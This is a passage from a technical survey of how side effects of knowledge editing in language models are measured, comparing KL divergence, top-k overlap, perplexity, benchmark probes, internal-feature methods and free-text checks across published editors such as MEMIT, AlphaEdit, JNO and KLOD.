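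The test is also somewhat circular. The penalty limits how far an edit moves the outputs of certain layers, and KL divergence measures how far the model's final output has moved, so we would expect the two to agree. Their agreement shows that KL divergence and top-k overlap are good measures of how much an edit disturbs the model. It doesn't show that they are good measures of how much the edit harms the model, because the experiment includes nothing that separates harm from disturbance, such as human judgements of whether the changed outputs are worse.

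### Harmless and harmful changes

Suppose that, after a prompt about a museum's location, the unedited model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "the" 0.3, because it might also write "the city of Paris". An edit that swaps the two probabilities produces a divergence of 0.10 nats, but no user would care. If the second token were "Rome" instead of "the", the swap would produce the same divergence, but the model's most likely answer would now be wrong. The divergence depends only on the probabilities, not on what the tokens mean. Top-k overlap has the same limitation, since top-1 overlap is zero in both cases.

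This probably inflates the damage that Liu and colleagues measured on zsRE. The edits may mainly have taught Llama-3 the terse form of the zsRE answers, and the overlaps fit this explanation. With the strongest penalty, Llama-3 kept the same first choice on 82.6% of the zsRE questions, but 91.8% of its top ten tokens stayed the same, as one would expect if the edits mainly reordered plausible openings. On CounterFact, where the model only completes a sentence, the top-1 overlap was slightly higher than the top-10. GPT-2 XL, which was not trained to answer instructions, does not show the zsRE pattern, since its first choice was more stable than its top ten.

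A change of style is still a side effect, and an operator who wants a model to keep its original style should count it. But a large divergence on zsRE is weak evidence that the model has lost facts.

The same difficulty makes it hard to set any general threshold. With the strongest penalty, the divergence on Qwen was 0.029 nats on CounterFact and 0.918 on zsRE, more than 30 times as high, although the editor, penalty and number of edits were the same. Neither figure alone is enough to judge whether the edited model is fit for use. Pinsker's inequality gives a useful bound only when the divergence is small. An average of 0.015 nats guarantees that at most about 9% of the probability has moved on an average prompt, but 0.918 nats allows up to 68%.

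An average can also hide large shifts on a few prompts. A mean of 0.05 nats could come from small shifts on every prompt, or from a shift of one nat on one prompt in twenty and none on the rest. The second case is much worse for someone who asks one of the affected questions. Reporting the share of prompts whose shift exceeds some threshold, or the shifts on the worst few per cent, would distinguish the two cases.

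### One position in the text

Both Neighbourhood KL and the measures of Liu and colleagues use the model's prediction for the first token after the prompt. This avoids teacher forcing but leaves out all later tokens. If a model answers "the city of Paris" before an edit and "the city of Rome" after it, its first-token distribution may be the same both times. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture longer-range dependencies or alternative valid continuations.

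KL divergence does extend to whole continuations. For a text $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the divergence between the two models' distributions over complete texts is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,P^*(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

An evaluator can estimate it by having the unedited model write several continuations of the prompt $q$, feeding each one to both models, and adding up the divergences token by token. In the example, the sum would include the change at "Paris". The procedure still uses only text written by the *unedited* model, so it misses the passages that the edited model would produce after its first wrong word. It also needs many more predictions per prompt, and the total grows with the length of the text, which makes it even harder to set a threshold for too much change.

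### The prompts still decide what comes to light

Replacing the Neighbourhood Score with a better measure, but keeping the standard prompts, would not have exposed loud facts. On those prompts, ROME's KL divergence on GPT-2 XL is about a fifth of FT-L's, which would give an evaluator even more reason to prefer ROME. When the edited sentence is placed before the prompt, ROME's divergence is more than three times FT-L's. Liu and colleagues ran their penalty experiment on CounterFact's usual prompts. A divergence of 0.015 nats on those prompts does not limit how far the same model's output could diverge after a sentence about one of the 2,000 subjects it was edited on.

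## Published editors scored again with distribution measures

Liu and colleagues also used KL divergence and top-k overlap to compare ten published editors. Each editor made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch and was tested on the standard neighbourhood prompts. The ten include EMMET, which extends ROME to batches, and NAMET, which targets very large batches. They also include RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit, which trim the weight change after computing it. RECT, for example, sets the smallest entries to zero.

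The table lists the editors in order of Neighbourhood Score. All figures are percentages except the divergence.

| Editor | New answer wins, edit prompt | NS | KL (nats) | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 |
| RECT | 96.8 | 87.9 | 0.42 | 76.9 |
| PRUNE | 97.5 | 87.8 | 0.43 | 76.8 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8 |
| NAMET | 97.4 | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8 |
| EMMET | 99.8 | 87.3 | 0.54 | 74.4 |
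| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 0.63 | 71.2 |
| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 84.1 | 1.09 | 62.4 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 1.15 | 61.2 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 0.09 | 97.7 |
| RLedit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 5.62 | 2.6 |

On this data set, all three locality measures rank the editors in the same order, except for WISE, but the gaps between editors change under the distribution measures. For example, PMET is less than 4 points behind MEMIT in NS but almost 16 points behind in top-1 overlap, and its divergence is 2.7 times MEMIT's.

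The first four editors score almost the same on every measure. RECT and PRUNE mainly address the damage that builds up over long sequences of edits, so they probably have little effect when all the edits are made at once.

### AlphaEdit and its null space

AlphaEdit is half a point behind MEMIT in NS, but it changes the model's first choice on 29% of the prompts, against 23% for MEMIT. It replaces MEMIT's penalty with a constraint on the weight change $\Delta$:

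$$\Delta K_0 = 0$$

The columns of $K_0$ are keys from ordinary text, so an exact solution would leave the layer's output for all of them unchanged. But ROME's formula inverts the matrix $C$, which is possible only if ordinary keys cover every direction. If they do, the only exact solution is to change nothing. AlphaEdit therefore has to treat directions in which ordinary keys have small components as if those components were zero, and Liu and colleagues attribute the extra damage to this approximation.

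Their penalty experiment gives an idea of how much protection is missing. Even with one hundredth of its usual penalty, MEMIT disturbed the output less than AlphaEdit by both distribution measures, although the two had almost the same NS. This result applies to a single batch, whereas AlphaEdit's designers were mainly concerned with sequential edits.

EMMET requires the edited layer to store every new fact exactly, as MEMIT would if its penalty approached zero. Its divergence and overlap (0.54 nats and 74.4%) nearly match those of MEMIT with a tenth of the usual penalty (0.54 nats and 74.3%), which is a useful check on the measurements.

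PMET and AdaEdit caused a larger disturbance, but the new answer won on about 92% of paraphrase prompts with either editor, compared with 80% for MEMIT. EMMET, however, reached 90% with about half the divergence of PMET or AdaEdit.

### WISE and RLedit

WISE has the best distribution scores by a wide margin, largely because few of its edits succeeded. The new answer won on 18.0% of the edit prompts, up from 7.6% before editing. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, WISE raised edit success from 13.7% to 13.8% and had a top-1 overlap of 99.4%. An editor that changed nothing would have an overlap of 100%, so a distribution measure is only informative alongside the edit success rate.

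WISE's low NS is harder to explain, since the model's first choice changed on only about one prompt in forty. One possible explanation is that NS, the two-answer score, is computed with each candidate answer appended to the prompt. WISE checks the input to determine whether to use its stored edits, so the text of the new answer may be enough to trigger them. Nobody seems to have tested this.

RLedit's failure on CounterFact is obvious under either kind of score, but its failure on zsRE is easy to miss if only accuracy is measured. On zsRE, token accuracy under teacher forcing was 36.7% after RLedit's edits, compared with 38.6% for the unedited model, even though the top-ranked token had changed on 98% of the questions.

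Whether the distribution measures separate editors better than the old score, NS, also depends on the model. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit trails MEMIT by 4.7 points in NS (68.6% against 73.3%) but by only 0.6 points in top-1 overlap (62.9% against 63.5%).

### Rankings on two data sets

Liu and colleagues argue that the ability to protect other knowledge is intrinsic to an editor, so a good measure should rank editors similarly on CounterFact and zsRE. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is about 0 for unrelated rankings and negative for opposed ones. On Llama-3, the average τ was 0.10 for the scores that use reference answers and 0.82 for the distribution measures. The averages were 0.11 and 0.62 on GPT-2 XL, and −0.18 and 0.72 on Qwen2.5, where they tested nine editors and left out RLedit.

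These coefficients include the unedited model as an extra entry in the ranking, where it comes first under every distribution measure by construction. Without it, the Llama-3 averages are 0.12 and 0.77, so the contrast hardly changes.

A more serious problem is that the average for the reference-based scores mixes two comparisons. One compares exact match on both data sets (0.28). The other compares NS on CounterFact with token accuracy on zsRE (−0.09). These two scores have different weaknesses, and their disagreement shows that at least one of them ranks editors badly, but not which one.

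The zsRE results point to token accuracy:

| Editor | Token accuracy on zsRE | Top-1 overlap on zsRE | KL on zsRE (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 100 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 43.3 | 46.0 | 0.59 |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3 | 32.6 | 0.92 |
| PMET | 47.8 | 13.1 | 2.29 |
| AdaEdit | 48.0 | 13.8 | 2.19 |

On zsRE, token accuracy ranks these editors almost in reverse, giving the highest scores to those that disturbed the model most. The edits may have taught the model the terse form of the zsRE answers, which would explain this. On CounterFact, NS and the divergence give the same order for nine editors out of ten. The low τ is therefore strong evidence against token accuracy on zsRE but weak evidence against NS.

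Stable rankings are also limited evidence that a measure is valid. A measure that gave unrelated rankings on similar tests would be suspect, but a measure can give stable rankings and still measure the wrong thing. Edit success has a τ of 0.98 but doesn't measure locality, and ranking the editors alphabetically would give a τ of 1.

Some of the instability in the rankings may be correct. By divergence, WISE ranks first of the ten on CounterFact and seventh on zsRE. Without WISE, the τ for divergence rises to about 0.97. On zsRE, WISE raised edit success only from 38.1% to 40.6%, while success on rephrased questions fell from 37.6% to 2.0%. It seems to have damaged the model there in a way it did not on CounterFact, and a good measure should reflect that difference. The penalty experiment is better evidence for the distribution measures because the strength of the protection was known in advance.

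### JNO's distribution results

Liu and colleagues compared only editors developed by other researchers. The two later sets of distribution results both come from papers proposing a new editor.

In June 2026, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* introduced JNO. The paper uses the usual definitions of locality for its main results, and also measures KL divergence and top-k overlap on 200 edit requests from each data set, using Llama-3-8B. JNO has a gate that blocks an edit when the planned change looks unlikely to produce the intended answers, so the paper reports results with and without the gate. GLAME, one of the baselines, uses a knowledge graph to identify what else an edit should change.

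| Editor | KL, CounterFact | Top-1, CounterFact | KL, zsRE | Top-1, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.43 | 77.4 | 0.62 | 45.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.62 | 71.4 | 0.93 | 32.4 |
| GLAME | 0.56 | 73.4 | 0.83 | 35.8 |
| SUIT | 0.49 | 75.1 | 0.72 | 38.5 |
| JNO without gate | 0.37 | 80.5 | 0.24 | 67.4 |
| JNO | 0.32 | 83.6 | 0.15 | 76.8 |

The version without the gate is the fairer comparison, because a refused edit cannot do damage. It still beats every other editor in the table, narrowly on CounterFact and by a wide margin on zsRE. The gate let through 98.8% of zsRE edits on this model in the main experiments, yet it raises top-1 overlap by more than nine points. The paper's explanation is that each refusal also changes the model that later edits start from.

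There are reasons to wait for a replication. The figures for MEMIT and AlphaEdit almost match those of Liu and colleagues, who made 2,000 edits in one batch. JNO's experiments made edits in sequence and added neighbouring facts to every request, so the close agreement is unexpected. MEMIT also did much worse in the main results. After 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama-3, its NS was 47.4%, slightly below chance, against 65.6% for AlphaEdit. A model with that score is very unlikely to have kept its first choice on 77% of the neighbourhood prompts, so the two sets of results probably come from different edited models.

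### KLOD's results at several positions

*KLOD*, from August 2026, measured divergence at more than one point in the text. KLOD is a fine-tuning method whose loss has three parts. The first raises the new answer's probability until it reaches a threshold, normally 0.85. The second keeps the relative probabilities of all other tokens close to their old values at the positions where the model predicts the answer. The third keeps the model's predictions within the prompt close to what they were.

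The table shows results on locality prompts after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LocFT-BF and OVERTONE are also fine-tuning methods. The last column gives the percentage of token predictions that match the unedited model's.

| Editor | KL within the prompt | KL at the answer | Matching predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.14 | 13.91 | 1.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.54 | 4.81 | 15.8 |
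| UltraEdit | 3.22 | 4.52 | 6.4 |
| LocFT-BF | 2.48 | 10.14 | 1.9 |
| OVERTONE | 2.38 | 9.73 | 1.8 |
| KLOD | 0.14 | 1.13 | 44.8 |

The ranking depends on the position measured. LocFT-BF has lower divergence than AlphaEdit within the prompt but twice as much at the answer. KLOD has the lowest divergence at both positions, and its advantage holds from the median to the 99th percentile, so its lower average is not due to a few easy prompts. Still, more than half of KLOD's predictions on these prompts differ from the unedited model's.

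KLOD also measures damage on the edit prompt itself, where some divergence is intended. For a single-token answer, let $p$ and $p^*$ be the new answer's probability before and after the edit, and let $q$ and $q^*$ be the distributions over all other tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. The divergence then splits exactly into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^*)=\underbrace{p\ln\frac{p}{p^*}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p^*}}_{\text{change in the new answer}}+\underbrace{(1-p)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)}_{\text{change among the other tokens}}$$

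Raising the probability of an almost impossible answer to 0.99 produces a divergence of about 4.6 nats even if the edit disturbs nothing else. On its edit prompts, KLOD had a total divergence of 4.94 nats at the answer, of which the divergence among the other tokens, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)$, was only 0.15. For LocFT-BF the figures were 15.94 and 8.97. But KLOD's loss penalises divergence among the other tokens on these prompts, so its low value mainly confirms that the training worked. The locality prompts are a more independent test.

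The comparison with LocFT-BF and OVERTONE is also cleaner than the one with AlphaEdit, because all three fine-tuning methods went through the full set of edits repeatedly in shuffled batches, while AlphaEdit worked in batches of 100. *KLOD* nevertheless describes the edits as sequential. AlphaEdit's divergence at the answer, 4.81 nats, is almost eight times the 0.63 that Liu and colleagues measured on the same model and data set. The two experiments differ in the number of edits, their arrangement and the positions measured, so it is unsafe to compare divergences across papers.

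### What other 2026 papers report

Most editor papers still rely on the older definitions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a way of making edits one at a time that gives the same weights as editing all the facts in one batch. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, they evaluate it with success rate, generality and locality, which they call "standard metrics", and their main results include no measure of the output distribution. The names Wei Liu, Zhiying Deng and Ruixuan Li appear on both this paper and the one that criticised the standard locality scores. *MuEdit*, *MetaKE* and *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, also from 2026, likewise score locality against reference answers or by comparing two answers.

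These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. With the new method applied to MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, locality on CounterFact was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. The score probably counts how often the model's first choice matches the data set's answer. The paper describes locality as whether the model "preserves the original output for unrelated inputs", but by that definition the first 1,000 edits would have changed almost nine in ten unrelated answers. Matches with the data set's answer are rare even without editing. The unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an earlier model in the same family, matches exactly on only about 15% of these prompts. If the score does count matches, the locality figures could be quite good, but the table has no row for the unedited model.

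### Editors that use neighbouring facts

Another approach gives the editor some neighbouring facts while it plans the edit. The editor may then learn to protect only the kind of fact it was given. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* offers a partial test, because it evaluates one such editor, JNO, on more than one kind of prompt.

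For every edit, JNO collects related facts that should change and stable facts from other relations. It does not train on the answers to the stable facts. It compares their keys with the key $k_i$ of each fact it wants to write and computes an exposure score $d_i$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between $k_i$ and any of the stable keys. It then adds a penalty

$$\alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\,\|v_i-Wk_i\|^2$$

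where $v_i$ is the planned output and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The closer a stable fact lies to the edit, the more it costs to move the layer's output.

JNO's gains are largest on facts of the kind it was given. RippleEdits, a benchmark for the wider effects of edits, tests whether facts from independent relations stay unchanged. On Llama-3, JNO scores 72.4% on this test, against 58.7% for the best competing editor. Without the gate it scores 66.5%, almost 8 points ahead. Removing the penalty lowers JNO's score to 56.1%, so the neighbouring facts account for much of the gain. On CounterFact's standard neighbourhood prompts, which keep the relation and change the subject, JNO with the gate leads by only 1.6 points (76.6% against 75.0%).

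Some of the benefit therefore extends to a different kind of prompt, but most of it does not. The two tests use different data sets and scoring rules, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide. The competing editors also had to write the neighbouring facts into the model as extra edits, which may have lowered their scores. JNO's designers acknowledge that holding back more of the related facts for testing would test generalisation more rigorously.

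The choice of neighbours also affects the score. When the designers replaced 30% of them with neighbours from other edits, JNO's score on independent relations fell from 72.4% to 63.9%.

KLOD can protect neighbouring facts without training on them. Its loss uses only the edit prompts, yet removing the term that protects the other tokens reduced matching predictions on locality prompts from 44.8% to 9.2%. Part of KLOD's advantage comes from making weaker edits, since its success on paraphrases was 47.4%, against 55.8% for LocFT-BF. But with its threshold raised to almost 1, KLOD's success on paraphrases was 62.4%, and it still kept 19.5% of its predictions on locality prompts, compared with 1.9% for LocFT-BF.

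The distribution results for JNO and KLOD don't include prompts that mention the edited subject before asking about someone else. Adding that mention to the test prompts put FT-L ahead of ROME and MEMIT. JNO's stable facts are mostly about the edited subject itself, and KLOD's training prompts end with the edited answer, so neither method trains the model to move on to another subject.

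## Broad and random probe sets

Neighbourhood prompts and prompts that name the edited subject both test for damage where a designer expected it, but some damage occurs elsewhere. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, trained models of about 100 million parameters to judge claims as true or false. They took 10,444 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking data set, reversed the model's verdict on one claim at a time by ordinary gradient training, and recorded which other verdicts changed. The average edit changed about 180 of them, or 1.7%. They could see no reason why one claim affected another, and the pattern looked "essentially random", so no short list of prompts written in advance could have covered it.

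The damage was also uneven. One edit in twenty changed more than 390 other verdicts, and one claim in twenty flipped under more than 1,088 of the edits.

### Kinds of probe

Evaluators mostly draw broad probes from four places:

| Probe | Example | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Random facts | "Chile is a country", after an edit to "A viper is a vertebrate" | Share of answers unchanged |
| Questions from another data set | Natural Questions, after zsRE edits | Accuracy |
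| Ordinary text | Wikipedia articles, web pages | Perplexity |
| Task benchmarks | PIQA (physical reasoning), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Accuracy |

(Some evaluators also use banks of open-ended prompts to elicit free text.) Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of $T$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

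A model that gave every token of the text a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower is better.

### Random facts

Hase and colleagues also compared random probes with probes about the edited subject. They built a data set of facts about people that pairs each edit with a question about another property of the same person. For example, an edit about an award that the chemist Mary Good received is paired with a question about where she studied. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same after a single edit. SGD is ordinary gradient training, and SLAG is a new way of training KE's auxiliary network.

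| Editor | Random facts | Another fact about the same person |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 58.6 | 41.5 |
| KE | 53.6 | 40.8 |
| SLAG | 63.5 | 47.9 |

Testing on random facts made every editor look 13 to 17 points better. After ten consecutive SGD edits, 26.4% of the answers to random questions were unchanged, compared with only 6.4% of the answers about the same people.

Accuracy on the random facts fell by two to three points after a single edit, although the model changed more than a third of its answers. Most of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another. On zsRE, about 96% of correct answers stayed the same after an edit, compared with 75% of incorrect ones. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much an edit has changed, although someone who only cares about correct answers can ignore much of this change.

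Accuracy can also stay level because new correct answers offset lost ones. Meng and colleagues avoid this with a measure they call drawdown, which counts the unrelated facts that the model used to get right and now gets wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues use the same word for any loss of performance on data sampled independently of the edit. They tested four editors on T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, and with each one the model lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy on Natural Questions. One of the four was KE, which succeeded in only 4% of its edits, so the test did not distinguish an editor that worked from one that barely did anything. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the model was not fully trained to answer questions and that the edits gave it a little extra training.

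The MEND paper contains an example of damage that a random question would rarely reveal. After a small T5 model was edited to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as the president of Mexico, it also named him as the vice president. MEND's poor Neighbourhood Score on CounterFact, which tests close neighbours, later showed the same weakness on a large scale.

### Ordinary text

*One Mask to Rule Them All* reports perplexity on 70,000 tokens sampled from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The ROME figures are averages over models with one edit each, while each MEMIT model had 1,000 edits.

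| Model | Unedited | ROME, 1 edit | MEMIT, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 44.51 | 17.90 |
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 9.46 | 9.59 | 10.78 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.43 | 8.07 | 7.66 |

On GPT-2 XL, a single ROME edit multiplied perplexity by 2.5 on average, to 44.51. In the worst cases perplexity rose above one million, and the model could no longer predict English. The average must exclude those cases, because one of them among a few thousand edits would have pushed it into the hundreds. ROME's small loss in Neighbourhood Score on the same model barely reflected this damage.

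A software error may explain part of the rise. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that the original code used different versions of the subject's key in different parts of the update formula. On GPT-J, using one averaged key everywhere preserved sequential edits much better. *One Mask to Rule Them All* ran ROME through the EasyEdit toolkit. If EasyEdit's version has the same error, the perplexities are partly due to that error rather than to ROME itself.

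WikiText perplexity is also a lenient test for these two editors. The ordinary keys that both protect came from Wikipedia, so the test measures damage on the kind of text they were built to preserve. Conversations or computer code would make a more independent test.

### Task benchmarks

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-J on PIQA after 100 successive CounterFact edits. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. MEMIT, SERAC, T-Patcher and IKE ended between 74.6% and 75.3%, ROME at 52.1%, fine-tuning at 49.6% and MEND at 48.9%. They give no score for the unedited model, but SERAC and IKE leave the model's weights unchanged, so their scores are probably close to the unedited model's. By that standard, MEMIT and T-Patcher lost almost no accuracy, while ROME, fine-tuning and MEND scored close to chance.

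T-Patcher's 75.0% would be misleading by itself, because its edits changed most predictions on ordinary neighbourhood prompts. ROME showed the opposite pattern, changing few predictions on neighbourhood prompts but scoring near chance on PIQA. But the neighbourhood results are for single edits, and the PIQA scores were measured after 100. Yao and colleagues found that ROME performed well for up to ten successive edits and had deteriorated by 100, so its PIQA score probably reflects accumulated damage.

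### How many random probes it takes

Suppose an edit harms a share $q$ of all unrelated prompts, and an evaluator tests $n$ prompts drawn independently at random. The chance of missing the damage altogether is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If the edit harms 2% of prompts, ten probes all miss the damage with probability $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. With 100 probes the probability falls to 13%, and with 149 it falls below 5%. If an edit harms a fraction $q$ of prompts, reducing the probability to 5% requires about $3/q$ probes, or about 3,000 when it harms one prompt in a thousand.

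By the same formula, an evaluator who finds no damage on any of the ten probes can be 95% confident only that the edit damaged at most 26% of unrelated prompts.

These numbers assume that the score detects every harmed prompt. If it detects only half of them, the test needs twice as many probes, or about 300 in the 2% example. Accuracy cannot detect harm on questions that the model already got wrong before the edit.

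Small probe sets are less of a problem for comparing editors. Ten prompts for each of 1,000 edits make 10,000 prompts, which is plenty for estimating an editor's average rate of damage. That average doesn't help much if someone is about to deploy one particular edit. But the worst failures are the easiest to find. If an edit has raised perplexity to a million, almost any probe will expose the damage, provided somebody tests that edited model.

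### Probes that resemble one another

Neighbourhood prompts are not independent. The ten in the Darrieux record are all about a person's native language, and three of them are about François Bayrou. If an edit either harms all ten or spares all ten, they give no more information than one prompt, and the chance of missing damage that affects 2% of prompts is 98%, instead of the 82% expected from ten independent prompts.

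Real neighbours lie somewhere in between. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent prompts that would estimate the rate of damage equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten prompts give as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Adding more prompts of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent prompts cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 here.

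An edit is more likely to harm neighbours than random prompts, which can outweigh this disadvantage. Suppose it harms 20% of neighbours and 2% of random prompts. Testing ten independent neighbours would miss the damage 11% of the time, slightly less often than testing 100 random prompts. Correlation between the neighbours would reduce that advantage, but they can still reveal damage that spreads along the edited relation with fewer prompts. Random prompts are useful for finding damage whose pattern the designer could not have guessed.

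### Damage that random text almost never reaches

Some damage from a ROME edit appears only after the text names the edited subject, because the edit takes effect at that name. Random text rarely includes it. If a subject's name occurs once in every ten million tokens (an invented but plausible figure for a minor public figure), a 70,000-token sample has about a 0.7% chance of containing it.

Even if a sample contained the name, its perplexity would barely change. If the edit lowered the log-probability of each of the next 100 correct tokens by 5 nats, each would become about 150 times less likely. Averaged over 70,000 tokens, this would add 0.007 nats to the loss and raise GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.80 to about 17.93. A change that small would look like noise, and it is about the size of the rise after 1,000 MEMIT edits.

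Results from Yao and colleagues show the same gap between the two kinds of probe. T-Patcher had one of the highest PIQA scores, but most of its predictions changed when the edited sentence came before a question about a neighbour. A larger random sample would be a very inefficient way to find such damage. If the name appears once in ten million tokens, an evaluator would need about 30 million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

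### MMLU against purpose-built questions

Unstructured editing installs the content of a whole passage instead of a single fact. Earlier work in this area had measured locality by asking a few MMLU questions after each edit. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, suspected that this test was too blunt and built another. For each of 1,000 edits from UnKEBench, an existing data set, they collected three probes:

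- a Wikipedia passage on a related topic that shares no facts with the edit;
- a random Wikipedia passage, excluding the 100 most relevant to the edit;
- a short, unrelated question from a data set of single facts.

They then measured how similar the edited model's output on these probes was to the unedited model's. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. UnKE and AnyEdit are editors designed for passages. The similarity scores compare the meaning of the two outputs, with identical texts scoring 100.

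| Editor | MMLU accuracy (%) | Similarity, all probes | Similarity, related passages | Similarity, random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME | 63.7 | 78.5 | 76.6 | 79.1 |
| MEMIT | 64.0 | 83.2 | 80.6 | 83.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| UnKE | 63.3 | 82.3 | 80.4 | 83.5 |
| AnyEdit | 62.6 | 86.2 | 83.4 | 86.2 |

(The study also covers two fine-tuning methods, but their similarity scores differ between its tables.)

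On MMLU, the five editors lost 0.2 to 1.6 points, while similarity fell by 14 to 22. ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of two texts, fell by 37 to 52. The contrast was much the same on a second set of 975 edits. Xiong and colleagues conclude that MMLU is not enough to measure locality, and credit their own test's sensitivity partly to its careful choice of probes.

The choice of probes seems to have mattered less than the scoring method. Random passages changed almost as much as related ones, and in the second set they changed slightly more with all five editors. MMLU accuracy changes only if the model switches to or from the correct option, whereas a similarity score changes with any rewording. Counting how often the edited and unedited models choose the same option on MMLU would show whether the probes or the scoring method explains the difference, but the study reports only accuracy.

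The similarity scores show that the outputs changed substantially. Before editing, the model's answers to the edit questions scored 63 against the new text, which is roughly what two answers to the same question with different content would score. Scores of 78 to 86 are about halfway between that and identical text. The scores don't show whether the new outputs were worse. AnyEdit has the highest similarity and the lowest MMLU accuracy of the five, so an evaluator might choose it based on one test and reject it based on the other. But with only a few MMLU questions per edit, a one-point difference could be chance.

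### Comparing internal features over a general corpus

All these probes read the model's output. MNEME, a method from Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, looks for side effects inside the network instead. It works in four steps:

1. Run the original and the modified model over the same 200 million or so tokens of general text, and record the vectors in one middle layer. The text comes from the Pile, a large mixed corpus, or from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.
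2. Train a crosscoder on the pairs of vectors. This is a small network that describes each pair with a few active features out of roughly 100,000, and then reconstructs each model's vector from them.
3. Find the features whose contribution has become stronger or weaker in the modified model.
4. Have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most, and assign it to a category such as religion.

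MNEME can find damage without a guess about where it is and without the data used to modify the model. Kassem and colleagues tested it on three models that had undergone unlearning, a procedure used here to remove knowledge of biological, chemical and computer weapons. MNEME was 92% to 98% accurate in predicting which MMLU subjects the models had become worse at, compared with 47% for random guesses.

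Other results were more mixed. For a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, the method predicted the affected subjects with 92% accuracy but found only 63% of them. For a model fine-tuned on harmless instructions, it identified harmful changes with 92.9% accuracy, while a simple baseline in which GPT-4o guessed from the type of training reached 94.1%.

Kassem and colleagues tested MNEME on unlearning and fine-tuning, not on fact edits. They acknowledge that general corpora are weak on rare capabilities and that the method still struggles with narrow fine-tuning. A fact edit is even narrower. If the edited subject were mentioned once in every ten million tokens, the whole corpus would name it about 20 times, which is probably too few for the crosscoder to learn a feature for it. Kassem and colleagues suggest oversampling text on rare topics, which for a fact edit would mean adding passages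 that name the edited subject.

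## Checks on freely generated text

Suppose an edited model answers a question about Montesquieu's native language with "French, although he grew up in London and wrote mainly in English". A score based on the first token would miss the errors in the rest of the sentence. A generation-based check lets the model write freely and evaluates the text.

Free text is harder to score than a fixed answer, because a good reply can take many forms. Evaluators have measured surface properties such as repetition, searched the text for an expected string, or had people or other models read it.

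### Repetition and word overlap

Meng and colleagues already scored freely generated text when they evaluated ROME. They used two formulas, and for both they prompted the model with the name of the edited subject.

The first formula measures fluency by the entropy of short word sequences:

$$-\sum_k f(k)\log_2 f(k)$$

Here $f(k)$ is the share of the text's word pairs that are the pair $k$. The score is a weighted average of the entropies for pairs and triples. A text made of 80 different pairs has a pair entropy of about 6.3 bits, while one made of eight pairs that each occur ten times has 3 bits. The score therefore drops when a model repeats itself, as one edited with KE did when it wrote "medicine medicine medicine", but false text scores as well as true text if it is equally fluent. MEND more than halved GPT-2 XL's Neighbourhood Score but lowered the entropy only from 626.6 to 624.2 (apparently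 in hundredths of a bit).

The second formula compares the words in the generated text with those in reference texts about other subjects that share the *new* answer. After an edit that moves Pierre Curie into medicine, the reference texts would be about people who really worked in medicine. A higher score indicates a more successful edit, and ROME raised the score from 31.9 to 41.9. Neither formula measures much of an edit's effect on unrelated prompts, because both score text about the edited subject.

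The entropy score is not a reliable guide to fluency either. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with FT-L, using 50 facts, and were 1.3 times less likely to rate the ROME text as more fluent. Yet the entropy scores on GPT-2 XL were almost equal, at 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for FT-L.

### Articles about a subject and its neighbour

Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, moved from single sentences to whole paragraphs. For each edit, they asked the model for two articles, one about the edited subject and one about a related subject. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the first article is about the tower and the second is about the Champ de Mars, the park beside it. Each prompt lists properties the article must cover, such as the city, country and nearby landmarks. They found the related subjects through WikiData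 and built 3,867 such pairs from CounterFact and 3,522 from zsRE.

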